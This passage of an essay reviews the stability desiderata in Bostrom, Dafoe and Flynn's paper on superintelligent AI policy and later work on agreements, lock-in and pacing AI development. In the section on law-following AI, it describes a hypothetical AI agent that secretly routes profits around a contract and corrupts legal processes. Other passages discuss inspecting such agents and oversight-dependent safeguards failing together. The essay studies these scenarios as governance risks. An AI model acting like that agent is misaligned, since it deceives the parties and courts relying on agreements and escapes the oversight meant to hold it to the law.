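Governments could instead try to keep up with rapid change. Under "speed and decisiveness", Bostrom and colleagues want it to be possible to change constitutions quickly and to impose global arrangements much faster than states now negotiate treaties. But hasty regulation is one of the losses they expect from turbulence. A state that can rewrite its constitution in a week is also a less reliable partner, because it can abandon its commitments just as fast.

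Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn therefore also accept being able to moderate the pace of AI so that slower deliberation can work. This avoids rushing constitutional changes but conflicts with expeditious progress. It also still requires at least one decisive act, because a limit has to bind every major developer. In Gan's model, when a single lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety benefit of a common rule.

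Adaptability conflicts with stability only if stability means keeping existing rules. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a "super-persuader", an AI that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. They suggest that the law might then recognize a person's consent only if that person had a qualified AI adviser. A legislature could apply this rule to contracts signed after a fixed date and leave earlier ones in force, so people could still rely on their existing agreements.

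This compromise fails if the earlier agreements are the problem. Suppose super-persuaders had talked thousands of people into selling their homes for almost nothing before the legislature acted. Upholding those contracts would preserve stability but leave the victims without their homes, while cancelling them would make everyone else less sure that their own contracts would be upheld.

### Order and lock-in

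Conditional stabilization could bring more order than any other item on the list, but with greater drawbacks. A singleton or a regime of intensive surveillance might end an AI race and keep dangerous weapons out of circulation, but whoever ran it would hold the kind of concentrated power that conflicts with the continuity desideratum. *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI* says that global surveillance "seems terrible on the face of it" and asks whether there are less sweeping options.

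Preparing such measures could also provoke the conflict they are meant to prevent. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that it might help to favour paths that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage, which it could use to stabilize the world in an emergency. But Katzke and Futerman argue that nuclear-armed rivals would see such an advantage as a threat to their survival, because it could undermine their deterrents. Those rivals might attack data centres and chip factories before the AI project was complete. Reserving the measures for emergencies would not remove this risk, because the capacity for them has to exist beforehand and rivals would react to it.

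Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over seemingly harmless research. They think an attack would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The risk of provoking a war may therefore be greatest when stabilization seems most urgent.

If stabilization succeeded, the resulting order might last too long. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that an institution that relied on human-level AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years. Earlier regimes were vulnerable to foreign powers, rebellion, the deaths of their leaders and new technologies that favoured new values. An AI-run institution could store exact records of its goals in many places and correct any copying errors. If its AI systems seemed to be drifting from those goals, it could restart an unchanged copy of an earlier system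 and ask it to decide. With unchallenged military and economic power, it could also watch potential rivals closely enough to stop them from building comparable weapons.

Finnveden and colleagues claim only that lock-in would be feasible, given enough investment and reliable methods for making AI pursue intended goals. They add that some stability may be crucial for preserving liberal democracy, so lock-in need not be bad. Whether it is bad depends on which values the institution preserves and whether it can revise them.

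Non-turbulence offers little protection against locking in a bad regime. A permanent dictatorship could keep order, soften disruption and adapt its methods to new circumstances without reconsidering its goals. The case against such a regime has to rest on continuity, which opposes extreme concentration of power, and on adaptability, which requires that norms as well as methods can change. For anyone who cares about the distant future, a permanent bad regime is much worse than a decade of disorder from which society recovers. The choice is harder if the disorder could lead to a permanently worse outcome, as Bostrom and colleagues fear.

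### Whether stability favours the powerful

Continuity opposes greater concentration of wealth and power, even though an egalitarian might suspect that this concern for order protects the rich. If the holdings in the example went from 50, 30 and 20 to 80, 15 and 5, C would lose three quarters of its wealth and only A would gain. The forum post's summary of continuity as a wish to "sustain existing concentration and distribution of wealth and power" is therefore only half right.

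Permutation is a better case for the egalitarian, and Bostrom and colleagues admit in a footnote that some forms of it would benefit the poor. They distinguish a lottery from random role-switching. Suppose A, B and C hold 50, 30 and 20 units of wealth. If each unit is a ticket in a lottery for all 100, their chances of winning are 50%, 30% and 20%, so each one's expected wealth stays the same. In role-switching, each draws one of the three names from an urn and takes over that party's wealth. Each then has an expected wealth of 33.3 units, so on average C gains 13.3, B gains 3.3 and A loses 16.7.

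Bostrom and colleagues reply that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons typically want less inequality, not for a few of the poor to swap places with the rich. The example supports them, because the holdings after the draw are still 50, 30 and 20. An equal division would give everyone 33.3 for certain, the same as the average result of the draw but without the risk.

The reply is weaker if nobody is offering an equal division. C might then prefer the draw to keeping 20 units for good, particularly if AI is about to make present positions permanent. The reply also doesn't answer someone who believes that A acquired its 50 units unjustly and so sees no reason to preserve the present distribution.

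The paper's claim to be "somewhat neutral" between political views therefore holds better for non-turbulence than for continuity. Almost anyone, whatever their politics, would rather have 50, 30 and 20 than 45, 27 and 18. Bostrom and colleagues recommend continuity more narrowly, to people who dislike concentration or permutation on moral grounds or who expect to lose from them.

Policies against turbulence are less neutral than the goal itself, because they usually affect how resources are distributed as well as how much is wasted. A government that upholds existing contracts, property rights and borders prevents much chaos, but this mostly benefits those who already own the most. C could reasonably accept some waste in exchange for a larger share, since 30 units out of 90 are better for C than 20 out of 100. The influential actors whose views the paper takes into account are more likely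 to resemble A than C. Guaranteeing C a share of the gains, as universal benefit requires, would give C a much better reason to support stability.

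## What later work took from the idea

Cullen O'Keefe's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* is probably the most direct later use of the idea behind non-turbulence. It surveys legal tools for writing agreements that might last through the transition, as a promise to share the gains from AI would have to. O'Keefe takes the word "turbulence" from Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, cites the page on which they discuss it, and thanks Dafoe and Flynn for comments. He was then a law student at Harvard and a research affiliate of the Centre for the Governance of AI.

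Other authors use the idea in passing, cite the paper for something else, or propose similar measures with no sign that the paper was their source. A similar proposal is weak evidence of influence, because people worried about rapid change long before 2016.

### Agreements made before advanced AI

O'Keefe uses "turbulence" more narrowly than Bostrom and colleagues do, to mean the difficulty of making long-term agreements when advanced AI may bring radical change. That prospect gives people a reason to make such agreements in advance, but it also makes the agreements harder to write.

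Ordinary contracts have the same problem on a smaller scale. In a California case of 1944, a customer had signed a long-term rental for neon signs, and wartime limits on night lighting then made the signs useless. O'Keefe thinks advanced AI would make such problems worse in three ways:

- **Uncertainty.** The parties know what could happen but not what will, as with the toss of a coin.
- **Indeterminacy.** The parties do not even know what could happen. Someone who rolls a die without knowing how many sides it has cannot say whether a seven is possible.
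- **Unfamiliarity.** The parties may know what will happen but not what it will be like. O'Keefe's example is knowing that he will be sent to Uzbekistan, where he has never been.

The parties cannot write clauses for outcomes they have not imagined. If they were only uncertain about which outcome would occur, they could list the possible outcomes and write a clause for each, if there were not too many.

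O'Keefe proposes that the parties agree now to be bound by some decisions that they or others will make later, when they know more. They would also limit those decisions now, because a court will not enforce an agreement that leaves each side's duties too vague. He calls this "constrained temporal decision transmission" and describes five tools for it.

| Tool | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
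| Options | One party keeps an offer open, and the other may accept it later | The holder can only accept or refuse terms written in advance |
| Impossibility doctrines | A court releases a party when events destroy a basic assumption of the agreement | Courts set a high bar, and the equivalent rule for treaties has no clear record of success |
| Contractual standards | The parties use a broad term, such as "best efforts", and apply it to later circumstances | Courts may refuse to enforce a term that is too vague |
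| Renegotiation | Certain events oblige the parties to negotiate new terms | Talks may fail, or one party may have become much stronger |
| Third-party resolution | An expert, a dispute board or an arbitrator settles disagreements | The process can be costly, and some decisions still need a court to enforce them |

O'Keefe calls an agreement stable if it preserves what its drafters intended, even if this means departing from the literal terms. Impossibility doctrines therefore count as a source of stability, even though they let people out of their contracts. American contract law excuses a party whose task no longer makes sense, but not one whose task has merely become more expensive. A builder need not finish repairing a grain elevator that has burned down, but a shipowner who agreed to carry wheat to Iran for a flat rate must still deliver it if the Suez Canal closes and the voyage grows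 from 10,000 miles to 13,000.

### A pledge to share profits

Suppose an AI company pledges to pay a public fund 20% of its annual profit above $100 billion. Years later, its AI systems produce benefits worth $500 billion a year, but the company gives most of them to its shareholders as free services and reports an annual profit of $60 billion. The company would owe nothing under the literal terms of the pledge.

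A contractual standard could prevent this. The pledge could cover all economic benefit that the company and its owners receive from AI, in whatever form, and have an arbitrator value it. If the arbitrator accepts the figure of $500 billion, the company owes 20% of $400 billion, or $80 billion. The arbitrator sets the value later, with better information, but the parties have already chosen the percentage, the threshold and the purpose. Valuation is the weak point, because some benefits may have no market price. A court might also find the clause too vague unless the contract gave the arbitrator a method.

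The parties could instead agree to renegotiate if profit stopped being a good measure of what the company gains. By then the company may be far more powerful than the fund. If failed talks ended the company's duty to pay, it could offer $1 billion and expect the fund to accept. O'Keefe suggests correcting such an imbalance in advance, for example by making the stronger party pay a large sum if talks fail.

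Suppose the contract sets that payment at $80 billion. The fund will then refuse any offer worth less than that to it, and the company will refuse any offer that costs it more. They may still find an exchange that is better for both, such as computing capacity that costs the company $70 billion to supply and is worth $90 billion to the fund. The original drafters could hardly have specified that exchange, because they could not know what computing would cost or what the fund would need.

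Both versions of the pledge rely on courts or arbitrators who can make the company pay. O'Keefe acknowledges that these tools are usually used for changes less radical than advanced AI, and he does not examine how legal arrangements fared in comparable transitions. His report explains how an agreement can adapt while the legal system works, but gives little reason to think the system would keep working.

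### AI agents that break the law

O'Keefe later identified a more specific threat to such agreements in a forum post, *Law-Following AI 3*. He imagines two leading AI companies, X and Y, that consider splitting their future profits if both adopt minimum safety measures. The deal would remove much of their reason to race, but X worries that Y will build an AI agent whose goal is to maximize the value of Y's shares. The agent might secretly earn money through a second agent and send cheques directly to Y's shareholders. X would struggle to claim a share of that money, because it would never pass through Y's accounts. Y's agent might also corrupt the legal process, so that X could not enforce even a good claim at a reasonable cost.

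X would probably refuse the deal even if Y's managers were honest, because a company acts only through its agents. O'Keefe proposes that both companies promise to use advanced AI agents only if those agents follow the law, and to instruct them to treat the agreement as binding. A neutral inspector, bound to confidentiality, would check the agents and how the companies developed them. In a dispute, neither side could use AI to its legal advantage unless the other had equal access to the same technology.

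O'Keefe expects the resulting agreement to have gaps but be better than nothing. Inspection seems hardest, because the inspector has to predict how an agent will behave after deployment, when it may have much more to gain from breaking the law. A commenter on the post pointed out that laws can be unjust and differ between countries. O'Keefe agreed that questions of jurisdiction remain unresolved, and added that AI could speed up social change enough to strain existing ways of thinking about how law develops. Turbulence could therefore make it harder to say what following the law requires.

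### Other works that cite the paper

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, briefly cite Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn for the idea of turbulence. They argue that people worried about AI's present harms should cooperate on policy with people worried about its distant dangers. One of their reasons is that present problems can increase "society's general turbulence" and so leave society more vulnerable to advanced AI later. They expect AI's effects on surveillance, jobs and military power to become more disruptive as its capabilities grow.

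Bostrom and colleagues are concerned with turbulence that the transition to superintelligence would cause. Stix and Maas extend this concern to the turbulence a society already has when the transition begins. If they are right, a government that manages present job losses well is also preparing for superintelligence, even if it doubts that superintelligence will ever arrive.

Stix and Maas's main proposal is closer to the paper's method. They recommend "incompletely theorized agreements", a term from constitutional law for agreements on practical measures between people who disagree about the underlying theory. Such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible. The vector field method is likewise meant to find policies that people can support without settling whose political views are right. But Stix and Maas take their proposal from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein,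 so the resemblance is probably a coincidence.

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) is interested mainly in the paper's method. He considers the paper the closest earlier work to his own question, whether a superintelligent AI could legitimately hold limited authority over people. He objects that Bostrom and colleagues do not say which conditions are necessary or classify the ways an arrangement can fail. Under his own framework, an arrangement is inadequate if it fails any one of six conditions, and superintelligent authority fails four.

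One of the six, institutional resilience, concerns whether an arrangement copes with stress, which is close to non-turbulence, but Rost derives it from the political scientist Francis Fukuyama's work on institutional decay, not from the paper. He also finds that safeguards which normally work independently would weaken together under a superintelligent authority, because they all depend on people being able to oversee it. This bears on turbulence too, because a society that relies on its courts to catch what its regulators miss has less protection than people expect if both fail for the same reason.

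Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) cites the paper on the benefits AI could bring, a point that relates more to expeditious progress than to stability. There is little evidence that the paper changed policy. In its case study, the University of Oxford claims effects on public opinion, parliamentary committees, AI companies and philanthropic funders up to the end of 2020. It attributes them to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, testimony by researchers and joint work with companies, but connects none of them with the paper. Because the paper came out as a chapter only in 2020, the case study is weak evidence about its influence since then.

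### Later work by Dafoe and Bostrom

In *AI Governance*, the opening chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, Dafoe groups the extreme risks of AI into four clusters: "inequality, turbulence, and authoritarianism"; war between great powers; failures to control AI; and the erosion of values by competition. He says he drew this grouping from a 2020 work of his own. Dafoe also co-wrote the desideratum with Bostrom and Flynn, which makes its influence on the chapter more likely but does not prove it.

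The first cluster joins turbulence with the concentration of wealth and power. The 2018 paper treated the two separately, although it presented turbulence as a possible cause of concentration. In the chapter, Dafoe describes how concentration could also cause turbulence. If AI reduces the share of income that goes to workers, it could erode the relative equality that democracy depends on. Together with polarization and other shocks, this could destabilize the social order and give rise to radical alternatives. Surveillance and autonomous weapons could then make a totalitarian regime harder to remove.

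If both effects are real, they could reinforce each other, and a government that cared only about order would still have a reason to limit inequality. This weakens the egalitarian suspicion that stability mainly serves the rich. But grouping the risks together makes it easier to overlook an orderly transition that leaves all the power with a few people.

Dafoe also explains how disruption can begin before a technology has changed much. Workers and companies that expect to lose from it may resist, and in past technological revolutions the results ranged from minor regulatory protection to revolution. States that expect to decline may act aggressively while they still can. The losses are hard to insure against because it is hard to predict who will bear them. O'Keefe's parties cannot write a clause for every outcome for the same reason.

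In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) makes a concrete proposal, which the 2018 paper avoided doing. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), and people and governments around the world could buy their shares. The host country, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalize them, impose special punitive taxes on them or force foreign owners to sell. Bostrom hopes this could bring the world to superintelligence with "a minimum amount of negative-sum conflict", in which the parties together lose more than they gain.

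The proposal would reduce conflict in two main ways. First, it uses property and company law, which people already understand and courts enforce, so nobody has to negotiate a new international institution in a hurry. Second, it gives powerful people and rival states something to lose. A country that owned 10% of a company worth $20 trillion would lose $2 trillion if it destroyed the company by sabotage. Bostrom admits that shareholding would not at present persuade America's rivals to give up their own AI projects, but thinks it might make those projects less urgent.

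In a later version of the proposal, Bostrom argues that American property rights have been more reliable than American promises to other countries. Britain helped develop the atomic bomb under wartime agreements that promised continued cooperation, but Congress cut Britain off from the technology in 1946. Congress can override even a ratified treaty by passing a later law. By contrast, the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners whose property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue in American courts.

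Bostrom acknowledges that the US government has not always protected property rights. During the Great Depression, it cancelled contract clauses that promised payment in gold, and many Japanese Americans lost their property when it interned them in the Second World War. Both happened in national emergencies, so property rights may be least reliable in the turbulent conditions for which he recommends them. His suggestion of combining several protections, such as placing data centres in different countries, partly addresses this problem.

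The proposal also favours continuity, since it largely preserves the present distribution of wealth. To compare it with a nationalized American project, Bostrom uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. World share ownership scores perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96. Open investment is thus less unequal, but still extremely unequal. A commenter on LessWrong objected that it would legitimize a huge windfall for founders and early investors whose work had increased the risk of catastrophe. Someone replied that governments could still tax such gains more heavily.

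Bostrom repeats much of the earlier argument about strained institutions, but neither the July nor the August 2025 version lists the 2018 paper among its references. He cites *Superintelligence* and Dafoe's research agenda, among other works, on this point. He is presumably drawing on long-held views that the 2018 paper also expressed.

### Proposals to pace AI

In their 2018 paper, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn accepted moderating the pace of AI as one way to make slow deliberation possible, and in 2026 people in the AI industry made similar proposals. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development deliberately. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The legislation would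 include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help build the next one. These proposals share a concern with the 2018 paper, but that does not show that they drew on it.

A 90-day wait would give outside experts time to test a model and a regulator time to hold a hearing. That would not be long enough to draft a law like the EU's AI Act, let alone negotiate a treaty. Amodei's plan would therefore do more for institutions that already have the power to act than for those that would first have to be given it.

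Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The charge is more plausible for compulsory risk assessments and outside tests, because large companies can bear the fixed costs more easily than small ones. It is less plausible for a waiting period for the strongest models, which mainly slows the leaders and gives others time to catch up, although it would also slow a newcomer about to overtake them.

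*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) makes an economic case for limiting speed that does not depend on institutions being strained. It models a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology that may be safe or dangerous. The firm cannot reverse any step it takes. People learn about the danger both by scaling the technology up and by waiting, but scaling up risks irreversible harm and waiting delays the benefits.

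The firm's interests differ from society's because it gets more of the gains or suffers less of the harm. Suppose the technology is worth 10 to society if it is safe and −10 if it is dangerous, while the firm gets 20 or −10. If there is a 40% chance that it is safe, society expects to lose 2 but the firm expects to gain 2, so the firm will go ahead unless somebody stops it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator should set an "adaptive speed limit", a cap on the technology's scale that can rise as evidence arrives. The firm pays nothing below the cap and may not exceed it. Their first theorem shows that this policy gives society the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm privately learns and however far its interests diverge from society's in the way the model assumes. Their second shows that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, no other policy both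 offers this guarantee and leaves the regulator with no reason to abandon it later.

The cap works because a firm that goes slower than the law allows has probably learned privately that the next step is riskier than the public evidence suggests. Suppose the public evidence puts the chance of safety at 60%, so society expects to gain 2 and the regulator permits the next step. If the firm privately learns that the chance is 30%, it expects to lose 1 and holds back, so society avoids an expected loss of 4. The regulator does not need to know what the firm knows, and should not penalize it for caution.

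Koh and Sanguanmoo deliberately leave institutions out of their main model but add them in a short extension, in which a dangerous technology can become safe as people develop laws or technical protections. This is harder once the technology is in wide use. If the yearly chance of success were 20% at a small scale and 5% at a large one, the chance of the technology becoming safe within three years would be 49% in the first case and 14% in the second. An adaptive speed limit is still the best policy in this extension, with a cap that accounts for the extra value of waiting.

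This extension comes closest to the argument for non-turbulence, but it assumes that the regulator revises the cap as soon as new evidence arrives. A real regulator might need months or years. If the cap stays too high in the meantime, the firm can take an irreversible step that the evidence no longer supports. The model also has only one firm, so it leaves out races between firms.
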